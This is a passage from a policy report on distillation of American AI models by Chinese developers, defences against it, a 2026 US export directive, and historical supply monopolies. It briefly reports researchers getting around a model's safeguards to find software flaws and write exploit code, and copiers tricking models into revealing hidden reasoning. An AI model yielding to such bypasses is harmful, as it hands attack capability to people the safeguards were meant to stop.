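Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The table uses this range for each company, with an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Implied tokens | Cost at $10 per million |
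|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | $14,000–$38,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | $0.3–0.9 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | $1.2–3.3 million |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.4–3.8 trillion | $14–38 million |

The Alibaba row is the least certain, because Lambert's estimate did not cover those exchanges. The real prices may also be lower, since the three agencies say Chinese companies share subscriptions bought in bulk. Even the highest figure is far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS gives for a leading training run.

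DeepSeek's share of the copied tokens comes to less than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates it used to fine-tune R1. CNAS says that the copied tokens, even divided among the three companies, exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, but the split was very unequal. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other providers, or from Anthropic undetected.

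The three agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. Paying for the exchanges Anthropic detected would have added less than 1 per cent to that figure. The figure is misleading mainly if, without distillation, DeepSeek would have had to spend far more to produce data of the same quality.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model found that distillation from R1 improved a small model much more than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained two versions of an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The version trained only by reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. The version trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for R1 itself.

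Copying can also take little compute. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another Alibaba model of the same size on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on the same competition from 27 to 50 per cent. Both experiments used a narrow test, and both copied a model whose reasoning was visible. Copying a model that hides its reasoning may bring smaller gains.

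But both students started from models that Alibaba had already trained at great expense. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in the first stage of training V3, the model on which it built R1. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a pass through R1's 6.4 billion fine-tuning tokens would take about 0.04 per cent of the compute used in that first stage, and even 325 billion copied tokens would take only about 2 per cent. Distillation makes the later stages of training cheaper, but a rival still needs many chips for the first stage and for serving customers.

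Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because some of what looks like Chinese ingenuity is copying, and copying at scale takes advanced chips. The second reason is weak, because the provider's chips produce the answers and training on them takes little compute. CNAS argues nearly the opposite, that distillation spares Chinese developers' scarce compute. Chip controls can still limit how good the student's starting model is and how much reinforcement learning its developer can do afterwards.

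Nobody has measured how much distillation improved the leading Chinese models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. A proper test would require training a leading Chinese model with and without the copied data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles. CNAS thinks copying would produce this pattern, since practical skills may be easier to extract, but it would also appear if Chinese developers gave priority to useful skills.

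CNAS also infers that distillation must work, because otherwise these companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error". At the prices in the table, their use of distillation is weak evidence that it has a large effect, because a company that spends $3 million on answers needs only a small improvement to justify the expense.

Copying is also limited because the teacher model has to exist first. A student can exceed its teacher if its developer adds good training, but a rival that relied on copying alone would stay behind. The measured lag of four to eight months is consistent with this, but it could also result from having fewer chips. Once one Chinese developer has copied a skill and published the resulting model's weights, others can learn from that model without using an American provider's model.

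### Defences and their side effects

A provider can refuse to serve anyone whose identity it has not checked. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Genuine applicants in these groups, many of whom have the least money and paperwork, now face more checks too. Checks on new accounts also do not cover conversations that legitimate customers have already had, and Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers purchase logs of those conversations.

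Many American developers hide their models' reasoning and show only the answer or a summary, which deprives copiers of some of the most useful training material. CNAS says copiers can still trick models into revealing some of their reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong.

Rate limits hinder copying only if each account sends many requests. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba's affiliates came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. In the later campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day, or about 850 each. A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would not have affected the average account in the first campaign. It would have cut the second by nearly nine-tenths, but the operators could have avoided the cut by spreading the work over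 30,000 accounts. Anthropic has seen one reseller network run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The limit would also stop a programmer whose software sends hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

*DistillGuard* points out that a single distillation query looks the same as a legitimate one, so providers have to look for patterns across many accounts. This is difficult because copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 22,500 copiers and almost 100,000 honest customers. Closing every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers, and reviewing the accounts by hand would mean reading a lot of private conversations.

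The three agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make them less useful as training data. An honest customer wrongly flagged as a copier would then get worse answers without knowing it. The damage to the copied model may also be temporary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing defences give a false sense of security, because their designers assume the copier stops training after distillation. A capable developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning, which could repair some of the damage.

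Companies that each see only part of a campaign could also recognise it by sharing information, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes American developers cooperating in this way. But sharing takes away some of their customers' privacy, and Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises not to share users' prompts, or the answers they get, with the companies whose models it hosts. Cloud companies also have less reason to help, since they earn money from many developers' models, including those of the accused Chinese companies.

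Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. A provider that sells to millions of strangers can make copying slower and more expensive, but can't stop it without giving up many of those sales.

### The June 2026 directive

The surest way for a company to prevent this kind of copying is to stop its model from answering users. For nearly three weeks in June 2026, the US government in effect made Anthropic do this with its two best models, although the government's stated concern was hacking.

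Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

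The government had learnt that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners could get what the order withheld elsewhere, at least for that task. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and officials had reason to worry that someone would find a more serious way around the safeguards.

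Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce based the order on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules about foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export, and three of its own published opinions suggested that it was not one. The military-intelligence rules name particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

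On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about failed safeguards. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

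Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, describe how businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that such access is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from its allies. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees, pool resources and keep open-weight models in reserve. The best of those models are mostly Chinese, so each sudden withdrawal gives American allies a reason to rely more on China, the rival Washington is trying to hold back. Clayton and colleagues' theory of coercion predicts this response.

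The interruption also gives a rough idea of how quickly copying can work. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable's launch. Customers could use Fable on only about 18 of those days, but the three agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable's output to train K3. If they are right, a rival can start using a model's answers within weeks of the model going on sale, so a provider that delays public access by a few months gains roughly that much time.

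## Earlier monopolies over materials

The United States has restricted advanced AI chips only since October 2022, which is too recent to show how such control changes over time. Some older monopolies over plants, minerals and oil have already ended. The useful facts about each are the holder's peak share of the supply, how it kept others out, what ended its control and how many years that took. World statistics before about 1900 are poor, so the shares for the older cases are round figures.

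### Cloves, quinine and rubber

In 1600 nutmeg grew only on the Banda Islands and cloves mainly on a few islands to the north, all in what is now eastern Indonesia. The Dutch East India Company conquered the Bandas in 1621. It killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants and brought in slaves to tend the groves. It kept the clove trees around Ambon, sent expeditions to fell those on other islands, and paid the Sultan of Ternate to accept the felling. In the 1660s it conquered Makassar, a port where smugglers had been selling cloves to its competitors. By then the company controlled almost all of the trade in both spices.

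The Dutch lost their monopolies over cloves and nutmeg when other people grew the trees. In 1770 and 1772, ships sent by Pierre Poivre, the French administrator of Mauritius, brought back clove and nutmeg seedlings. British troops later occupied the Dutch islands during the wars with France and took many more young trees for plantations in Penang and Sumatra. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Zanzibar was the leading clove producer. The Dutch had controlled nutmeg for about 150 years before the first seedlings were taken, and growers elsewhere needed another fifty or so years to take over the market.

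The Andean countries similarly supplied practically all the bark of the cinchona tree, the source of quinine, which was then the only effective drug against malaria. Several of their governments banned the export of seeds and live plants. British and Dutch collectors took some out in the 1850s and early 1860s, but most of those trees yielded little quinine. In 1865 the trader Charles Ledger obtained seeds of a much richer variety from Manuel Incra Mamani, a Bolivian who had worked with him for years. The British government turned the seeds down, and the Dutch bought about a pound of them. Within roughly 25 years, Asian plantations had displaced the Andean countries as the market's main suppliers.

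By the 1930s Java produced more than nine-tenths of the world's cinchona bark. Dutch planters and quinine makers had agreed in 1913 to manage prices and output jointly. Britain also had cinchona trees in India, but the Dutch had a variety with richer bark and had learnt to graft this delicate variety onto hardier roots. Dutch control lasted about fifty years, until Japanese troops took Java in 1942. Synthetic drugs kept the Dutch from regaining it.

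Brazil supplied more than half of the world's rubber in 1900, all of it from wild trees. It taxed the exports but did little to guard the seeds. In 1876 an Englishman, Henry Wickham, shipped about 70,000 seeds to Kew Gardens in London, apparently without breaking any Brazilian law of the time. Fewer than 3,000 germinated, and only 22 seedlings reached Singapore the following year. Plantation rubber overtook wild rubber in about 1913, 37 years after Wickham's shipment. Brazil could not start plantations of its own because a leaf fungus native to the Amazon, which had not travelled with the seeds, kills rubber trees that grow close together.

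### Nitrate from the desert and from the air

After defeating Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879–1883, Chile owned nearly all the world's large deposits of sodium nitrate, which lay in the Atacama desert. Farmers used the nitrate as fertiliser, and armies needed it for explosives. Around 1900, Chile supplied about two-thirds of the nitrogen the world bought for these purposes. A tax on nitrate exports brought in about half the government's revenue in good years, and the mining companies repeatedly agreed to limit output.

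In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia, another source of nitrogen, from air and hydrogen. Carl Bosch turned the method into an industrial process, and the first factory opened in 1913. A year later the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. The German state then paid for large new plants, because without them its army would have run out of explosives. Ordinary customers might have spent years comparing the cost of ammonia with the price of nitrate. Other countries built ammonia plants after the First World War, and by the mid-1930s Chile had only about a tenth of the market. Chile lost its dominant position over about twenty years, after holding it for some thirty years following the war with its neighbours.

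### Outsiders who kept selling

British colonies, chiefly Malaya and Ceylon, grew about 70 per cent of the world's rubber in the early 1920s. Prices had collapsed, so in November 1922 Britain introduced the Stevenson scheme, which limited each colony's exports to a percentage of its 1920 output and relaxed the limit when prices rose. The scheme worked at first, and rubber that had sold for less than 20 cents a pound in 1922 briefly passed $1.20 in 1925.

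The Dutch East Indies had refused to join the British scheme. Small farmers there already had rubber trees, so they could sell more rubber almost at once, and they also planted new trees. American tyre makers used far more reclaimed rubber, and Firestone started its own plantations in Liberia. The British share fell to a little over half, and Britain ended the scheme in November 1928, after six years. In terms of the fringe model described earlier, Britain was a holder that raised its price while a large fringe could expand.

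OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, lasted longer partly because oil fields take longer to develop. Its members produced about 55 per cent of the world's crude oil in 1973. That October the Arab members cut output and refused to ship to the United States and the Netherlands. Oil companies sent both countries oil from elsewhere and spread the shortage among all their customers, but the price rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 within a few months. It passed $30 after the Iranian revolution of 1979.

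Power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, drivers bought smaller cars, and oil began to flow from the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. By 1985 OPEC's output had fallen by nearly half from its 1979 level, and its market share had fallen to about 30 per cent. Saudi Arabia had made the largest cuts and was pumping about a third of what it had in 1980, while other members exceeded their quotas. Late in 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped limiting its output, and by the middle of 1986 oil cost little more than $10 a barrel. This ended thirteen years of high prices, but OPEC survived and later regained some influence, most recently by working with Russia.

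### De Beers

The South African company De Beers, founded in 1888, controlled the sale of rough diamonds for more than a century. For much of that time it handled 80 to 90 per cent of them. It bought other producers' output, stored surplus stones, and sold selected parcels to approved dealers at prices it set.

A producer that left De Beers's cartel could expect punishment. Zaire began selling its mostly low-grade diamonds independently in 1981. Their price fell sharply, which many in the trade blamed on De Beers releasing similar stones from its stockpile, and Zaire rejoined in 1983. In the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied, punishment was usually a sign that the cartel was weak. De Beers was able to punish producers because it had a huge stockpile and, as a single company, did not have to persuade a committee of governments to share the losses.

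De Beers's control over the diamond market weakened in the 1990s, when more Russian stones reached the market outside its system, Australia's largest mine stopped selling through it, and Canada opened new mines. In 2000 De Beers gave up trying to manage the whole market. Cheap laboratory-grown diamonds arrived later, so they cannot explain that decision.

### How China came to dominate rare earths

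Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with magnetic, optical and chemical properties that are hard to find elsewhere. Magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The elements are fairly plentiful but seldom occur in concentrations worth mining (IEA, *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*).

One Californian mine, Mountain Pass, was the main source of rare earths until the mid-1980s. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) describes how China overtook it. The Chinese government refunded export taxes from 1985 and in 1990 barred foreigners from owning mines. Chinese producers also had cheap labour, lax environmental rules and clays that are the cheapest source of the scarcer, heavier elements. Their output rose from 16,000 tonnes in 1990 to 73,000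 in 2000, while output elsewhere fell from 44,000 to 16,000. By 2009 China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply.

### The squeeze of 2010

In July 2010 China cut its export quota for rare earths by 72 per cent for the second half of the year, citing illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China soon reportedly stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain later that month, but China had also applied other diplomatic pressure, so the release is weak evidence that the embargo worked.

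Prices rose tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, one of the cheapest rare earths. An export quota set by weight tends to raise the prices of cheap elements by the largest multiple. If the right to export a kilogram costs $100, an element worth $3 a kilogram becomes 34 times as expensive, while one worth $400 goes up by a quarter. Terbium and europium are expensive, so panic buying and fear of worse restrictions must have contributed much of their tenfold rise.

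Exporters evaded China's rare-earth export quotas. In 2012 the Chinese government acknowledged that foreign customs offices had recorded more than twice as much rare-earth material arriving from China in 2011 as Chinese customs had recorded leaving. Exporters could also mix rare earths with iron and ship the alloy, until China extended the quotas to such alloys in May 2011. High foreign prices made this evasion profitable, as they do for smuggled chips, but China's own producers were smuggling the rare earths.

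Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, treat the rare earth embargo on Japan as a best case for economic pressure, since the supplier controlled nearly all the supply and the target badly needed it. They nevertheless find that market adjustments kept the cost to Japan low, and argue that studies which ignore such adjustments overstate what sanctions can do. Stockpiles helped less than one might expect. Alfaro and colleagues report that some companies would not release the rare earths they held because they feared they could not replace them.

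New mines opened too slowly to help much. The Australian company Lynas began producing at a plant in Malaysia in 2013, six years after getting approval to develop it. Molycorp reopened Mountain Pass but soon went bankrupt, and the mine shut. A new owner restarted it in 2018, with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada had meanwhile taken China to the World Trade Organization. They won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas in 2015.

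Buyers adapted faster. Suppose rare earths make up 1 per cent of a product's cost and have no substitute. If their price rises tenfold, their share rises to about 9 per cent, and an invention that halves the amount needed saves more than 4 per cent of the cost instead of half a per cent. As early as 2010, Toyota, Honda, General Motors, Hitachi and others announced work on products with less or no rare-earth content. Alfaro and colleagues searched patents worldwide, used a language model to pick out those that saved or replaced rare earths, and found that these patents surged outside China, outpacing the general growth in patenting.

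They also found the industries most exposed to the shortage did better in export markets afterwards. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, exports outside China grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster between 2010 and 2018 than before, relative to other industries, or about 3 per cent in total over eight years. In their economic model, new technology cancels almost all of the harm that China's restrictions would otherwise have done to other countries.

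This is good evidence that a shortage redirects research, but weaker evidence that the quotas backfired, because it compares industries and does not show that foreign manufacturers were better off than they would have been with cheap rare earths. Makers of storage batteries, the heaviest users on the list, also had other reasons to grow after 2010. In the model, China still makes a modest gain.

### Why refining stayed in China

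China's rare earth mines were easier to replace than its refining and magnet making. In November 2010, *China's Rare Earths Industry and its Role in the International Market* (Levkowitz and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2010) cited an official estimate that the United States might need up to 15 years to rebuild its rare earth supply. Fifteen years later, China still refined about 85 per cent of the world's rare earths. Its share of the most common kind of high-performance magnet rose from about half in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024.

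Rare earths are chemically so alike that refiners have to separate them in many small steps. If each step raised the ratio of one element to its neighbour by half, going from an even mixture to 99.9 per cent purity would take 17 perfect steps. Real plants use hundreds of tanks because the steps are imperfect and the ore contains a dozen or more elements. The ore often contains radioactive thorium too, which refiners have to dispose of safely.

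A new refinery also has to find buyers for cerium and lanthanum. Ores yield far more of these than of the valuable magnet elements, and the refinery can lose money if they go unsold. Few companies outside China make refining equipment, and buyers can wait years for it. Lenders want to see contracts before a plant is built, but customers usually won't sign long ones until the plant has proved itself. Chinese refiners have magnet makers nearby that buy in large volumes.

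Molycorp's bankruptcy shows another risk for investors in new supply. High prices during a restriction attract investment, but the country imposing the restriction can relax it before the operators of new plants have learnt to run them cheaply. China dropped its quotas after a legal defeat and may not have been trying to hurt Molycorp, but investors still have to allow for a restriction being lifted again.

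Governments have begun to cover some of these risks. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts China's share of refining at more than 90 per cent in 2023 and projects that it will fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if new projects open on time. But planned refineries outside China would handle only about two-thirds of the ore from planned mines, and planned magnet factories only a third. The IEA thinks about $60 billion of investment over a decade would meet the rest of the world's needs.

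### Rare earths as an answer to chip controls

In December 2024, when the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three minerals, though none is a rare earth. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports of these fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut or stopped production.

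A refusal to supply hurts car companies far more than a high price would. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. Even a 45-fold rise would therefore add about 2 per cent, or $900 on a $40,000 car. Without rare-earth magnets, a factory can't finish the car. China earns little from selling rare earths, but it can win concessions worth much more by threatening to withhold them.

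Some of those concessions involved chips. In July 2025, for example, the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to the magnet talks.

At the end of September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions on a listed company to foreign firms in which it owns at least half. Companies could no longer avoid the Entity List just by trading through an unlisted subsidiary. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

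China answered in October by adding five more rare earths to its own list. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese processing technology, much as the United States does with chips. The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and both sides then suspended their new rules for a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange. In effect, the United States left a known gap in its chip controls open so that it could keep getting magnets from China.

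In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to extend the Busan deal by two months, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Washington still restricted remote access to chips on 16 November. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion the next day and promised "necessary steps". Beijing nevertheless extended its pause on the mineral ban on 24 November. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who stressed that China was pausing some restrictions aimed at the United States but keeping its general licensing system.

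| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese licences for five more, and rules on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on these exports to US military users | In force |
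| American Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

China may be holding back because a threat loses some of its value once carried out, since every interruption gives foreign governments another reason to pay for refineries. Short extensions of the pause on export curbs also maintain the threat while China and the United States negotiate. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports American complaints that China has not fully kept its promises on rare earths.

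Japan's experience suggests that adapting once is not enough. After 2010 its government and companies cut the country's demand for rare earths by 30 per cent, but in January 2026 China tightened controls on goods with military uses bound for Japan. Japanese imports of raw dysprosium, an element that helps magnets withstand heat, fell by 82 per cent in the first half of the year, according to a headline in Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and was making a point about Japan's dependence, but a fall is plausible.

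### The cases side by side

| Material and holder | Peak share | How the holder kept control | What weakened it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloves and nutmeg, Dutch East India Company | Almost all | Conquest, felling trees elsewhere | Stolen seedlings | About 150 before the first escape, 50 more to lose the market |
| Cinchona, Andean countries | Almost all | Bans on exporting seeds | Seeds sold to the Dutch | About 25 after the best seeds left |
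| Cinchona, Dutch in Java | Over 90% | Producers' agreement, better trees | War, then synthetic drugs | About 50 |
| Rubber, Brazil | Over half | Hardly any protection | Asian plantations | 37 after the seeds left |
| Nitrate, Chile | About two-thirds | Ownership of the deposits | Synthetic ammonia | About 30, then 20 of decline |
| Rubber, Britain | About 70% | Export quotas | Dutch growers, reclaimed rubber | 6 |
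| Oil, OPEC | About 55% | Output cuts, later quotas | Other oil fields, lower demand | 13 |
| Diamonds, De Beers | 80–90% | One sales channel, stockpiles | New mines outside its system | About 110 |
| Rare-earth exports, China | 98% of mining | Export quotas | Evasion, thrift, a trade ruling | 5 |
| Rare-earth refining, China | Over 90% | Scale, know-how, licences | Subsidised foreign plants, slowly | More than 20 so far |

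People remember these cases because the holder became rich or lost its position dramatically, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary attempt lasts. Few people now remember that producers of copper, bauxite and bananas tried to imitate OPEC in the 1970s, with little lasting effect. Four of the cases were deliberate restrictions with fairly clear start and end dates: the Stevenson scheme, China's quotas, OPEC's years of high prices and De Beers. De Beers raises their average length to about 33 years, while the median is nine or ten. The cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's much larger samples lasted about five years on average. A forecast based only on the fact that a group of producers had agreed to restrict supply should start from five years and go higher only for specific reasons.

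Monopolies over materials usually lasted when the supply was slow to replace. The Stevenson scheme to restrict rubber exports faced competitors whose trees were already growing, and it failed in six years. Companies trying to compete with Chinese refiners have to find equipment, chemists and customers before they can sell anything.

### Chips and refineries

AI chips resemble refined rare earths more than oil. A newcomer to chipmaking or rare-earth refining can buy the raw material and still fail because it doesn't know how to turn it into a usable product at a bearable cost. Both industries depend on specialised machines from a few suppliers, and established producers keep learning from production volumes that the newcomer doesn't have. If chips follow the same pattern as rare earths, a rival could spend heavily for 15 years and still depend on the established producers.

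Chipmaking is harder to enter than rare earth refining in one respect. Nvidia's chips keep getting faster, so a fab that reaches today's standard in ten years will be far behind, whereas a new refinery can develop slowly and still catch up because pure neodymium oxide will be the same product in 2035. China's main chip fund raised nearly $50 billion in its latest round alone, which is close to the IEA's estimate of the cost of supplying the rest of the world with magnet rare earths, but the money has not produced a competitive Chinese AI chip.

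However, buyers of compute can reduce the amount they need much faster than buyers of magnets can. If Japan's 30 per cent saving took 15 years, it needed about 2.4 per cent less each year. Even the lowest commonly cited estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that AI developers can halve the compute needed for a given result in a year. A chip embargo also acts more slowly than a magnet embargo, because a car factory uses up its magnets within weeks while a data centre keeps using the chips it has. China can therefore use magnet controls to put pressure on Washington before the next summit, whereas American chip controls mainly affect what Chinese developers can do over several years.

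China also refines its rare earths at home under its own laws. The United States depends on its allies for chips, so in that respect its position is closer to OPEC's.

### Weights and seeds

Model weights resemble seeds because a thief needs only one good copy. The Dutch East India Company tried to destroy every clove tree it did not own, but it still lost control of cloves once seedlings reached Mauritius. A pound of cinchona seed taken to Java broke another monopoly in much the same way. Bans on exporting seeds helped only until one capable grower obtained some, and a licence requirement for weights would have the same weakness.

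A rubber tree takes five to seven years to yield, and Brazil kept selling rubber at high prices for more than three decades after Wickham took seeds out of the country. A company that downloads a leaked model can start using it the same day. The time earlier monopolies took to lose their markets after a material escaped their control is therefore far too long an estimate for model weights.

A leaked model becomes outdated as developers release better ones. But clove trees taken in 1770 produced the same cloves as the trees the Dutch East India Company kept, so the company had nothing better to offer. The comparison between model weights and seeds is most accurate for a government that wants to keep one dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, because an outdated model still has that capability.

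Model weights need chips to run, as seeds need land to grow. Warm, wet land was plentiful in Asia, and the Dutch could not have kept British or French planters from using it. Chips, however, are still scarce, and the United States and its allies control most of them.

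## Earlier attempts to deny rivals a technology

Most of the monopolies over materials existed to make money, but some governments have given up sales to keep a technology from their rivals. Britain tried this with textile machinery, the United States and Britain with uranium, and the Western allies with computers and machine tools. Governments still try it with equipment for making nuclear weapons.

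### British artisans and spinning machines

Between 1695 and 1799 Parliament passed ten major laws against exporting machinery or recruiting skilled workers to go abroad, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). The laws covered clocks, glass and metalwork as well as textiles. An Irish law of 1785 set a £500 fine and a year in prison for persuading a textile worker to emigrate.

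Parliament had good reason to worry about the workers as much as the machines. In 1783 a spinning mule, one of the most advanced British machines of the time, reached Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague, who had built simpler spinning machines there, could not put it together. In the 1820s British engineers and manufacturers disagreed before Parliament about what the French would need to copy such machines. Henry Maudslay of London thought drawings would be enough, but manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow said a foreigner would need a full-size machine. William Fairbairn said the French already had English machines and had failed to get them working. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overrated foreigners because he judged them by his own skill.

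Samuel Slater served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame. He sailed for America in 1789 after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder. Working from memory, he had Arkwright-style machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent. British laws against taking the technology abroad probably caused only part of that delay, since Americans were short of capital and had spent eight of those years at war with Britain.

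Other workers left too. *A History of Western Society* cites William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter whose family went on to build spinning machines in Belgium. French agents visited English workshops, probably at meal times, and offered high wages. Some French employers then sent their new workers back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit more people. The countries that gained from this did not object to bans in principle, and in 1788 Pennsylvania passed a two-year ban of its own.

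Customs officers could not stop the machines either. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's later research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. Parliament had exempted some hand tools for preparing wool as early as 1775 because the ban was causing job losses.

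Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept its controls on machinery exports until 1843. For nineteen years, a British mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his former employer could not legally sell there. British machine makers wanted those sales, but cotton manufacturers opposed them to hold back foreign competitors. By the 1840s several countries could make good machines themselves, so the ban partly protected foreign machine makers from British competition.

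### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, the raw materials for nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves chaired the Trust and ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, he had deposited $37.5 million in the Trust's special account by 1947. That was about 2 per cent of what the bomb programme had cost.

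The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey of more than fifty countries. Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of Shinkolobwe, a very rich mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their ores from the Soviet Union. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering rare ores* (1986) traces the history of this diplomacy up to 1954.

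In December 1945, the chairman of the Combined Development Trust reported to the chairman of its supervising committee how much the Trust's countries controlled (Groves, 1945).

| Uranium | Trust countries' share | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already mining it | 97% | not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon pay | 60% | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, if cost did not matter | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

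The last row mattered more than the 97 per cent figure, which made the Trust look close to a monopoly. Groves thought the Soviet Union could not use its poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and Stalin was willing to disregard them. Ore is also a small part of the cost of a bomb. If it makes up 2 per cent of the programme's budget, making it ten times as expensive adds only 18 per cent to the total.

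Even 3 per cent of world output could have been enough for a bomb project. Groves assumed that such a project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons. If the world mined 1,500 tons a year, a country with 3 per cent of that output would accumulate 100 tons in a little over two years.

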